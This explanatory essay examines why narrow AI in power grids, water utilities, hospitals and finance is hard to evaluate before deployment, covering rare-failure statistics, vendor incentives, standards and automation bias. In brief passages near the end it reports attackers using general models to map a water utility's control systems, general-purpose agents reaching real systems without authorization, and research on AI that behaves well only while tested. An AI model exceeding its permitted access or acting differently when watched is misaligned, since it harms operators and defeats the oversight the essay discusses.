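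The FCA's general position is that its existing rules are enough for AI. Those rules already require British banks and many other financial firms to test whether their important services could survive severe but plausible disruptions, which could include the failure of an AI supplier. But each firm tests only its own services, so the results don't show how the firms would affect one another.

Suppose ten investment funds use similar trading models, and each model sells £1 billion of shares after prices fall by 5%. If every £2 billion of sales lowers prices by 1%, one fund's sales lower them by only 0.5%. Each fund could test its model and reasonably conclude that it is safe. But if all ten sell, prices fall by a further 5%, which could set off another round of selling.

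The Bank of England completed a similar exercise, its system-wide exploratory scenario, in 2024. The Bank asked about 50 firms how they would respond to a severe market shock and studied how their responses would combine. The exercise didn't test AI, but regulators could use the same method and add a failure at a widely used AI supplier. The Bank's 2026 survey suggests starting with the three cloud and computing providers that dominate the market.

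Narrow models would make part of this exercise easier, because a firm can run its actual model on invented market data and record the output, whereas a manager can only estimate what traders would do in a crisis. Regulators could then combine the firms' outputs, calculate the new prices and run the models again. Firms would need access to models that their suppliers may control, and the invented prices would have to be realistic enough for the results to be useful. Grid regulators could similarly test every utility's forecasting model on the same cold snap, add up the errors and simulate the effect on the grid with power plants out of service.

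## Why evaluation comes after deployment

Some evidence about a narrow model can only come from using it. If its dangerous failures are rare, no trial before deployment will be long enough to count them, and nobody can measure how much staff rely on the model's advice until they start receiving it. Other evidence comes late for reasons that people could change, such as who pays for a test and how long committees take to write a standard.

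### How long it takes to show that failures are rare

If a voltage controller has a true failure rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3. Running for *n* hours without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above 3/*n* per hour.

To show that a controller's failure rate is below one per million hours, engineers need 3 million failure-free hours, which would take a single unit 342 years. Even with a failure rate of one per million hours, a thousand controllers would together fail about nine times a year.

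Testing a thousand independent units at once would cut the time to 125 days. But units that run the same software in the same weather aren't independent. If the correlation between their failures is just 0.01, the usual sample-size correction multiplies the testing time by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, from 125 days to nearly four years. Adding units would hardly help, because at that correlation even a million of them provide only about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. The 0.01 is assumed for illustration, and the correction comes from survey sampling, so it is only a rough guide for very rare failures.

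Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish failure rates below one in ten million per hour. For a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years with 10,000 copies on test, and they point out that testers can rarely afford more than ten. A rate of one in a million per hour falls in the band they call moderate, so by their argument, testing for it would be slow and expensive but not impossible.

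They also allow an exception that seems to suit forecasting. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the one-in-a-billion target drops to about 1.3 years. But that is roughly 417 million tests, each of which needs a realistic day of weather and demand, and a utility with ten years of records has only 3,650 days. Even if a model passes on all of them, its engineers can't rule out a failure about once every three years.

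The failure-free hours also have to include the conditions in which the model must work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for converting it into a figure for another environment. Three million failure-free hours in mild weather are therefore little evidence of how a model will perform in storms. To show that a model fails in fewer than 1% of severe storms, a utility would need 300 severe storms without a failure, which would take 300 years at one such storm a year.

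Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this either. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

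Testing is still worthwhile. About four months of running without a failure would show that a controller fails less than once in a thousand hours, and a test of that length is enough to reject a bad one. The statistics explain why evidence about the rarest failures comes late, but not why a hospital's technology chief can't say whether anyone has checked a model's accuracy.

### Live networks and incomplete simulators

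Engineers could learn about rare emergencies much sooner if they could cause them on purpose. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Microsoft-funded workshop of US officials, researchers and companies from five infrastructure sectors. Participants said that energy, water and communications operators can rarely take systems offline. When AI controls physical equipment, thorough testing can be prohibitively expensive or technically impossible.

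Operators may have some interest in exaggerating this difficulty, but the hours they do have for testing are the least like an emergency, because a sensible operator schedules maintenance when demand is low and the weather is calm.

Simulators avoid the danger of testing on real systems, but they leave out some of the problems those systems face. Stewart and colleagues note that researchers like simulated data partly because it is clean, with no gaps in the timestamps and no faulty sensor readings. A real emergency is likely to produce many of both. A simulator also contains only the connections its builders included. A simulation of city driving could easily omit, for example, the queue for Waymo's remote staff that held up its robotaxis in San Francisco.

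*SoK*, a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compares common assumptions in AI security research with the conditions that infrastructure operators face, and describes the wider mismatch between research and practice (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026).

| Researchers often assume | Operators usually have |
|---|---|
| Offline experiments they can repeat | Continuous operation and few opportunities to test |
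| Available data and models they can inspect | Incomplete measurements and components that vendors control |
| A system with clear boundaries | Dependencies on other sectors and shared AI components |
| A person who can oversee the AI | Staff who need the time and authority to override it |
| Experts, tools and procedures already in place | Capabilities they are still building |

The review covers the security of frontier AI (large general-purpose models and agents), which it explicitly distinguishes from narrow AI. Its description of operating conditions still applies to narrow AI, because a water plant's equipment is just as old and its maintenance periods just as few whichever kind of model it installs. Its description of research also fits much of the work on narrow models, including the tests on recordings from the Singapore water plant.

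Thapa and colleagues synthesized 226 sources qualitatively, and they caution that their synthesis doesn't measure how common each problem is. They also call the evidence on failures that spread between systems sparse. Only 23 of the sources dealt with such failures, compared with 157 on new means of attack and defense.

One proposal that would suit narrow models well is to measure how long it takes to contain a problem. Operators need to know this, but researchers usually grade a detector by its accuracy or speed. Suppose a detector flags a false water-level reading within two seconds, an operator takes ten minutes to confirm it, and a supervisor takes another five to approve closing a valve. If the tank overflows after 12 minutes, the approval comes too late, even though the detector was fast and accurate. An offline test can measure only the detector's two-second response, not the time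 people take to act on it.

### Models inside purchased tools

A utility that buys outage-management software or a protective relay may also be buying an AI model, even if it did not set out to. It will probably check that the product does what the contract promises, but its engineers may never evaluate the model separately.

Several companies can contribute to one product. Stewart and colleagues list the tool's provider, the firms that integrate the software and the developers of the underlying model, and warn that the product may not meet a utility's safety needs unless all of them understand its objectives. Some vendors know utilities well and are adding AI to existing products, while others know AI and see utilities as a new market. Each company could test its own part carefully without anyone testing the combined product on the utility's network.

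Even finding out what kind of model is in use can be hard. When Crichton and colleagues prepared for their workshop, they read federal agencies' reports on AI in infrastructure and often couldn't tell whether a system was generative or a traditional predictive model, and the two need different tests. A list of components would help, but Thapa and colleagues say that tools for compiling such lists are immature and that a list can establish where a model came from but not whether it behaves safely.

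Responsibility inside the operator may be equally unclear. One workshop participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass to one another. Responsibility could fall to the head of security, technology, information or data, and the most common solution was to share it or add it to someone's existing job. If no one is clearly responsible for the risk, no one has a strong reason to pay for testing before the purchase.

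### Updates and retraining

Earlier test results apply less reliably after an update. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one could be. They could see only one way for engineers to become confident that the repaired program was at least as reliable as the old one, which was to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

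They were writing about conventional programs, where an engineer may change only a few lines. Retraining a neural network can alter all its numerical parameters at once, so engineers can't limit their checks to the part that changed.

If a utility retrains a model every month and counts only the hours since the last update, a month without failures gives it about 730 hours of evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, that can't rule out a failure rate of one every ten days. Counting only those hours is too strict in practice, because the new version usually behaves much like the old one, and the utility can run both on stored cases to find where they differ. This comparison is useful and takes little effort, but it can't cover conditions that are missing from the stored cases.

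Retraining can also make a model worse because people acted on its advice. Stewart and colleagues list, in their table of what could go wrong with each use, the possibility that a maintenance team's interventions bias a predictive model toward ignoring outliers. Suppose a model warns that a transformer is overheating and a crew repairs it in time. The next year's training data will show overheating without a failure afterward. Unless someone records the repair, the retrained model may treat overheating as harmless. No test before deployment could have used this data, because it didn't exist until the crew acted on the model's warning.

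A utility could avoid these problems by never updating the model, but then its forecasts would get steadily worse as data centers and other new customers changed the pattern of demand. A reasonable compromise is to update on a fixed schedule, run the same difficult tests every time, and keep the previous version ready to restore. If the utility bought the model from a vendor, the vendor has to cooperate with this process.

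### The cost of testing for small operators

American infrastructure operators range from national banks to water providers with a few thousand customers. According to Crichton and colleagues, small operators tend to lack money, staff with AI skills and usable data. Some of their equipment is so old that it produces no digital output.

Testing costs small utilities more per customer than large ones. If a proper evaluation costs $300,000, a utility with a million customers pays 30 cents per customer, while one with 3,000 customers pays $100. The small utility will probably accept the vendor's figures instead, and it rarely has the bargaining power to demand better ones.

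Sharing evaluations would solve part of this problem. If 50 utilities of that size split the bill for one evaluation, the cost would fall to $2 per customer. The workshop's recommendations include informal cooperation, such as vetting products jointly. But small operators often configure their equipment to suit local needs, so a model trained on the same machine elsewhere may not work for them. A shared test could rule out bad products, but each utility would still have to check the remaining ones on its own system.

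Small operators also have less influence over technical standards. Crichton and colleagues warn that the standards may ignore these operators' limited resources and be too difficult for them to implement. Many utilities could then have a good standard without doing any local testing.

### Who gains from selling early

Stewart and colleagues say energy vendors are racing to put AI in their products, partly to show that they are modern. The first customers suffer the consequences of poor implementations and models that are still changing, which on a power grid could include accidents or blackouts. It may also be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable.

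Limits on liability can lead a rational vendor to skip tests that are worth doing. Suppose six more months of tests would cost a vendor $5 million in delayed profits and reduce the chance of a $200 million blackout from 5% to 1%. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $8 million, so they are worth doing. But if the contract limits the vendor's liability to $20 million, the tests save the vendor only $800,000, so it does better financially by selling now.

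Vendors care about their reputations, and a company that expects to sell to the same utilities for decades has more to lose than one contract. But this incentive works best when customers can tell which product failed. After a blackout during a winter storm, it may be hard to separate a forecasting model's contribution from the effects of frozen power plants and high demand.

Delaying deployment can also do harm. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of doing without AI as low for predictive maintenance but high for fault detection, because outages may last longer and crews may take longer to find dangerous conditions such as fallen lines. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. If the six-month delay also exposed customers to $4 million of preventable outages, the total cost would be $9 million, and the extra tests would no longer be worth it.

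The vendor could release the system in stages, starting with advisory use, which would bring in some revenue while the evidence accumulates. That only works if someone collects the evidence and if moving to closed-loop use depends on it.

### Why standards take years

Safety standards for conventional software generally start from a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do in each situation. Engineers then check the program against it. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians has no such specification, because its developers trained it on examples instead of writing rules. The National Academies conclude that existing methods for validating software are generally incompatible with machine learning. Standards bodies therefore can't simply extend their existing standards, and they are only beginning to write down how to reduce the risks.

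Rare failures are hard to evaluate even under established standards. IEC 61508, a basic safety standard for industrial electronics, grades systems from level 1 to level 4. According to the National Academies, traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software, but also recognizes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

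A standard has to work for everyone it covers, so it can be less demanding than some products need. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. A utility could easily make this mistake with a forecasting model. It has thousands of past forecasts to check, so it can estimate how often large errors occur even if no standard requires it.

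Culture also slows the work. The National Academies found little contact between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, and said that developers had already put systems into public use without ensuring that they were safe. Participants in the CSET workshop said that operators are used to pass-or-fail rules. A model that is right 99.7% of the time doesn't meet a rule that requires it to detect every fault, so someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Delay has some benefit, because a premature standard could lock in a bad test. But vendors keep selling in the meantime, and the European Union postponed its own testing requirements partly because the standards were late.

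### The argument from conservative engineering

Utilities have run dangerous equipment for over a century, and their engineers can fairly say that much of this worry ignores how they work. They adopt new technology slowly, keep a person between the model and the equipment, and install separate protection that works even if the model is wrong. On this view, an operator doesn't need to prove a model almost never fails, because the rest of the system limits the harm when it does.

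There is good evidence of this caution. Crichton and colleagues read federal reports in 2024 and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. They found that operators made only limited use of traditional AI there, partly for fear of causing errors. The National Academies report that safety engineers are also skeptical of machine learning, and that some safety standards forbid certain uses of it.

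Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, is a good example of careful adoption. Its studies of how a new power plant would affect the grid take 18 to 27 months, and it hopes an AI tool will cut that time by up to 80%. According to Stewart and colleagues, applicants will still be able to choose the conventional study, which gives engineers a baseline for comparison. An error in such a study could be expensive, but there would usually be months to find it before the plant was connected.

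Independent protection also greatly reduces the testing needed to demonstrate a low error rate. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a conventional relay fails to catch one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an uncaught error occurs once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take one unit 342 years. Engineers can instead check the controller's error rate with about 3,000 error-free hours, or 125 days, and the relay's with about 3,000 successful operations on a test bench.

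Aviation offers some historical support for deploying software before it can be fully evaluated. *Design for Validation*, a paper on avionics, considered the extent of the Airbus A320's dependence on digital flight controls premature. It quotes a British regulator who admitted that his agency, which had certified the aircraft, could not fully verify its software. Yet at the 2022 rate cited by the National Academies, a person could take a commercial flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. That figure covers jets in general, and the aviation industry has invested heavily in redundancy and rigorous testing. It supports careful engineering around software that nobody can fully verify, but it doesn't justify being less careful with the software itself.

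### Where the protection weakens

The calculation for the relay assumes that the controller and the relay fail independently. If 1% of the controller's errors come from a faulty sensor that also misleads the relay, uncaught errors become about 11 times as frequent. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written programs and letting them vote. Experiments can't confirm that such programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that matter, and Butler and Finelli found the other arguments for assuming independence too weak.

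AI may also become part of the protection system. Stewart and colleagues found a commercial example of AI that automatically adjusts protection settings. If one model both controls the voltage and decides when the relay should trip, the relay is no longer an independent check on the model. A utility could prevent this by setting limits that the model can't change.

Even a relay that works perfectly may protect the equipment by disconnecting customers. In the example above, the controller makes about nine dangerous errors a year, and the relay could interrupt someone's supply each time. A load forecast has no relay to back it up, only the reserve of spare power plants, which the same cold snap can disable.

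Slow adoption helps only if operators use the time to learn something. A utility that waits five years can learn from other companies' experience, but it will learn little if those companies used the model only in mild conditions and published no results. Stewart and colleagues also suspect that small utilities are adopting AI faster, in which case the cautious operators may not be the ones that matter most. Participants in the CSET workshop instead expected adoption to be concentrated among the organizations with the most money.

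Advisory use is the part of the argument most likely to weaken with time. Suppose a model makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. An operator who spends five minutes checking each recommendation will find an error about every 50 days, after 83 hours of checking. Most people would start to skim. A more accurate model makes this worse because each error takes even more checking to find.

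Stewart and colleagues list two further effects of depending on automation. Staff may do fewer manual checks, so hidden faults can go unnoticed until they become critical, and they can lose the skill to do tasks they no longer do by hand. Thapa and colleagues describe the same tendency to defer to automated advice and note that it predates frontier AI. Neither source measures how quickly this tendency develops among grid operators or how strong it becomes. The utility could still formally classify the model as advisory long after its staff had stopped questioning it.

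A shadow trial can't show whether staff will keep catching the model's mistakes after years of using it. Operators could measure this after deployment by adding a few wrong recommendations to their regular simulator training and recording the share that staff catch. If that share fell from 90% in the first year to 40% in the third, the utility would need to test and protect the model as if it controlled the equipment directly.

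## Whether near-term safety work should concentrate on narrow AI

One proposal is to concentrate near-term safety work on narrow AI. Better tests of narrow systems would take researchers and money that could go to other safety problems, including those of general-purpose AI. The proposal is easy to confuse with the claims that society should build narrow AI instead of general AI and that narrow AI is safe. Narrow systems aren't automatically safe; the first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan. If narrow AI were safe, there would be little reason to concentrate safety work on it.

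In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre argues against building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable, at least until developers can guarantee its safety. He calls the alternative "Tool AI" and thinks it could provide almost all the benefits, though some medical advances would take longer. Tool AI is a broader category than narrow AI because it includes, for example, small language models, which are general but neither autonomous nor very capable.

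Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are inherently safe, and his examples of tools include a chainsaw. For tools that act autonomously, he wants a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers might need centuries of failure-free operation to support such a figure for a voltage controller, unless they can rely on independent protection. Someone could agree with him about what to build and still want most safety researchers to work on general AI, because companies are building it anyway.

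### The case for working on narrow systems

The case for concentrating on narrow AI has four premises: operators already depend on these systems, investigators can observe their failures, safety engineering has methods for preventing them, and few people work on the problem. If all four are true, an extra year of work on narrow AI could well prevent more harm than a year spent on the risks of future systems. Several researchers defend parts of this argument, usually in support of a different conclusion.

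*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a well-known list of AI safety problems with real failures. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check how test drivers had behaved on past trips but rarely did, and federal investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture." A better pedestrian detector might have prevented the crash but would not have fixed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers.

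Their medical example is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer center spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented access to patient records, so the system was trained on guidelines and journal articles. It also adapted poorly to new evidence. Regulators approved a drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Medical guidelines then changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. No doctor was confident enough to use the system on patients.

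A few selected cases can show what a theory leaves out, but not how common each kind of failure is. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should give more attention to how organizations build, check and maintain AI. That would be useful for general AI too, and they don't compare the value of working on narrow AI with that of working on general AI.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is the best statement of what safety engineering offers, although it is about foundation models, mostly in the military. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing engineers' terms while loosening their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. On this view, nobody can show that a model is safe in general, just as aviation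 regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than all vehicles.

Khlaaf and Myers West want foundation models in critical systems to meet the same risk thresholds as any other technology. This demand is not an argument for working on narrow AI instead, but narrow models should meet these thresholds more easily because their developers know the intended use from the start. The two researchers add that training a model for general tasks increases the number of failure modes an evaluator has to consider.

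The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the threshold. The lowest of the four standard safety levels allows a protective function to fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, while the highest allows at most 0.01%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a function meets the lowest level's limit takes 30 trials without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the highest. A utility could run 30 realistic emergencies in a simulator, but it would struggle to devise 30,000 that differ in ways that matter.

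In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defenses against AI belong "downstream" of the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords, so they put more trust in email filters, secure software and hardened infrastructure. They expect these defenses to help against both misuse by people and AI that acts against its developer's intentions.

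Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support stronger infrastructure, but not specifically research on narrow AI. They also want defenders to have powerful general models. They expect organizations to require that any system work well in less critical settings before giving it access to consequential decisions. Epic's sepsis model, which was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when Michigan tested it, suggests that this is too optimistic.

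### Is narrow AI neglected?

The first three premises are well supported. The claim that few people work on narrow AI is harder to check, because published counts of safety papers rarely separate narrow from general AI, and funding figures that do are even scarcer.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk topics such as medicine, finance and misinformation. After dividing the credit for joint papers, the researchers counted nine company papers on medicine and nine on finance.

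Across companies and universities, 26% of the medicine papers and 18% of the finance papers were classed as safety and reliability research. That works out to about 24 safety and reliability papers on the two subjects in just over five years.

The true number is probably higher, because Strauss and colleagues identified medical papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", and would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and doctors. They had no category for power, water or transport, and they studied generative AI, so most narrow models were outside their scope. Their results are evidence that researchers neglect how generative AI performs in use, not that they neglect narrow AI.

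A review of older work, however, contradicts the complaint that safety researchers care only about hypothetical superintelligence. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, all from before November 2023, that Kasirzadeh analyzed with Balint Gyevnar. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce risk. Because the review covers only peer-reviewed papers, it misses much of the work that AI companies publish on their own websites, where more of the research on advanced AI may appear.

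The field has since become more practical, at least by its own categories. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. But the shift followed the field's move toward large language models, so more work on robustness doesn't necessarily help a power grid. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions won't improve a forecast of electricity demand during a cold snap.

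Counting AI safety papers may also miss work on narrow AI in critical infrastructure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) describes two largely separate groups of researchers. One studies highly capable AI, deception and existential risk, and the other studies present harms such as social bias. A study of electricity load forecasts that fail in storms wouldn't fit comfortably into either group.

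Doctors and engineers do study such failures, usually without calling it AI safety. The sepsis validations, the grid-control competitions and the many papers on Singapore's test water plant are all relevant to the safety of narrow AI, so the claim that few people work on it is too broad. The claim that few people work on failures that spread between systems has better support, and the CSIRO review also found little evidence on such failures.

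Public money for using AI on the grid is easier to find than money for testing it. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US government's Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science and energy, has more than $5 billion in commitments. In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced 278 projects under it, several of them on grid operations. The $5 billion covers far more than the grid, and the announcement doesn't separate evaluation costs from development costs, so neither shows whether testing is underfunded.

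### Severe harms and attacks from outside

Even if narrow AI fails more often, general AI could do more harm in total. Suppose failures of narrow AI in infrastructure cost $50 million each and happen 20 times a year, for a total of $1 billion a year. A catastrophe caused by general AI and costing $10 trillion would have the same expected annual cost if its probability were one in 10,000 per year.

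But the choice between narrow and general AI depends on how much an extra dollar of safety work would reduce the harm from each. If $10 million of testing cut the losses from narrow AI by 5%, it would save $50 million a year. The same money spent on general AI would have to cut the probability of the catastrophe by 5% to do as well. Nobody knows whether it would, and people who disagree about where safety work should go often disagree about this.

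Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations of this kind. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. They call this risk "speculative" because its true probability might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question.

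This is a good reason not to trust a precise probability of catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason to move researchers away from general AI, because someone has to do the research that would settle the question, just as astronomers had to keep observing the asteroid to find out about it.

Kasirzadeh responds to a related objection, that fixes for today's systems won't work on superintelligent ones. She points out that aviation safety also developed gradually, from early inspections to today's strict rules, as engineers learned from failures. The comparison works well for a forecasting model whose errors are survivable, but less well for a failure so severe that nobody could learn from it. She accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges. She proposes keeping unlikely catastrophes on the agenda but giving priority to risks that people can already measure and reduce.

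General-purpose AI has also become a practical concern for infrastructure operators. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an investigation by the security firm Dragos into attacks in 2025 and 2026 on Mexican government organizations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which sped up their work and helped them identify a system connected to the utility's operations. Dragos found no evidence that they reached the controls.

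The incident gives some support to both sides. General models made the attackers faster but, according to Dragos, didn't give them new ways to attack industrial equipment. The firm gives utilities mostly conventional advice, such as separating office networks from plant networks and requiring strong authentication.

In other incidents in 2026, general-purpose agents reached real systems without authorization. A utility that had tested every narrow model it owned could still have been exposed to either kind of incident, because it would not have installed the AI involved.

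Adopting AI slowly limits only the risks from a utility's own AI. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critique that accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of understating AI's impact, accepts that safety-critical fields adopt it slowly. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They list hospitals and power grids among the systems that are currently under-defended.

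Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in reply to Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify extraordinary limits on what companies can release. They answer that openly available models are at most months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of new abilities only briefly. They would rather help hospitals, grids and small agencies find and fix their weaknesses, partly with AI, though they admit that governments have a poor record of funding this work. If they are right, much of the work on general AI's risks should take place inside infrastructure companies, but it would be security work, which wouldn't show whether a load forecast fails in a cold snap.

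### Language models in the control room

The argument so far assumes that people can tell narrow AI from general AI. This is becoming harder as language models enter grid control rooms. In November 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al.) still described mostly potential uses, including a control-room assistant called eGridGPT, and called for rigorous testing and human oversight.

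California's grid operator began piloting a language-model tool that checks requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. The tool was meant to spot unusual requests and suggest next steps. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written for the operator, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan said the tool's suggestions would remain advisory.

Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the tool, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it is now in production. The grid operator receives more than 700 new requests a day from across much of the western United States, and staff take about 40 hours to review a day's outages. The tool analyzes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, and staff still make the final decisions.

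These figures measure speed, not accuracy, and Khuhro doesn't report how many problems the tool misses. A panel that included OATI and the grid operator was asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panelists recommended comparing the model with older methods, validating it separately for each use and region, and keeping people involved as a second line of defense.

If 10 of the 500 requests each night contain a serious error and the tool catches 95% of such errors, it would miss one about every two nights. Staff could find that error only by carefully reading requests the tool had not flagged, which is much of the work it is supposed to save.

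The tool has a narrow job but runs on a general model, so evaluators need to consider both. The job determines which mistakes matter, such as failing to notice that two important lines will be out at once. The model determines some of the ways those mistakes can happen. A language model can cite a maintenance procedure that doesn't exist, which an ordinary load-forecasting model doesn't do, even when its forecasts are badly wrong. A researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the same panel that language models sometimes invent types of data or ignore instructions.

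*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, a 2026 paper on grid switching, describes a general language model trained for one task. When a utility shuts off lines to prevent wildfires, the model recommends what else to switch off to relieve overloads. It produces a structured list of actions that other software can check before anyone carries them out. The model is therefore narrow in use and fairly easy to test, although it started as a general model.

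Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory trained what they call grid foundation models on voltages, power and frequency instead of text. The models are general within the power grid but useless outside it. Hendrik Hamann, a scientist there, says they can finish studies of new data-center connections in minutes instead of months, according to POWER. They could also help evaluators test more scenarios, since Hamann says operators now analyze only a handful of the billions that are plausible. But evaluators would first have to check the models against a slower simulator.

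Evaluators can also test a general model for a specific job. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,000 tasks on 39 grid networks. A language model receives an engineer's question in plain English and writes a program to answer it. The evaluator then compares the program's result with a known correct value. The results can help a utility choose a model, but they can't show whether the engineer asked the right question.

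Generality matters most when a system can choose among many actions. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a paper on nuclear control rooms, warns that most AI agents are designed to complete tasks rather than contain risk. A tool that can only rank maintenance requests has few ways to cause harm directly, but an agent that can also open files, run programs and send commands has many more. Evaluators have to test how such an agent uses that access as well as whether its answers are correct.

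### Work that serves both

Some safety work, such as keeping records, is useful whichever kind of model an operator has. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgment, but it is consistent with the difficulty of tracing AI's role in past outages. Records for an agent would have to be longer than those for a load forecast, because they would also need to include the documents the agent read and every action it took.

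Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers protected access to such records for generative AI in high-risk uses, with legal protection for participating companies. Hospitals and vendors could use the same arrangement for a sepsis model, which might help independent researchers find problems sooner.

Incident reporting is another example. Kasirzadeh recommends an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses. Suppose 50 utilities each have six near misses a year, and one in 300 such events leads to a blackout. Each utility would average one such blackout every 50 years, but a shared database would collect 300 reports in its first year. The same database could cover narrow and general models if the reporting form recorded which kind was involved.

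Preparing a fallback also helps with both narrow and general AI. Staff who can run a plant by hand during a storm can do so whether they have lost a forecasting model or a language-model assistant. However, an operator can stop using a bad forecast immediately, whereas after an agent misbehaves, someone also has to cancel its passwords and find out what it changed.

Parts of the power industry are already addressing narrow and general AI together. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organization, has launched SAFERai.power, an initiative to assess AI before utilities use it in operations. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the initiative will classify risks by how the AI is used and how autonomously it acts, and will produce an open-source assessment toolkit. More than 25 organizations have joined, including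 PJM and NERC. The federal Stormbreaker platform could also serve both kinds of AI, since its method for finding a model's limits suits narrow models too.

Other safety work doesn't transfer between narrow and advanced AI, so researchers and funders do have to choose between them. Researchers who study whether an advanced AI behaves well only while someone is testing it will learn little from a load-forecasting model, which just produces numbers. Testing that model on a hundred past storms won't reveal anything about deception.

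Whether to concentrate on narrow AI should depend partly on who is doing the safety work. A utility has the equipment, operating records and staff to test its own narrow models, but it has little influence over how AI companies train language models. It makes sense for utilities, hospitals and their regulators to concentrate on the systems they already use, as long as they also protect themselves against attackers who use general models. AI companies can study the inside of their own models, but they don't have access to a utility's control room during a storm. If they moved most of their safety researchers to narrow AI, few people outside the companies could take over the work those researchers do now.
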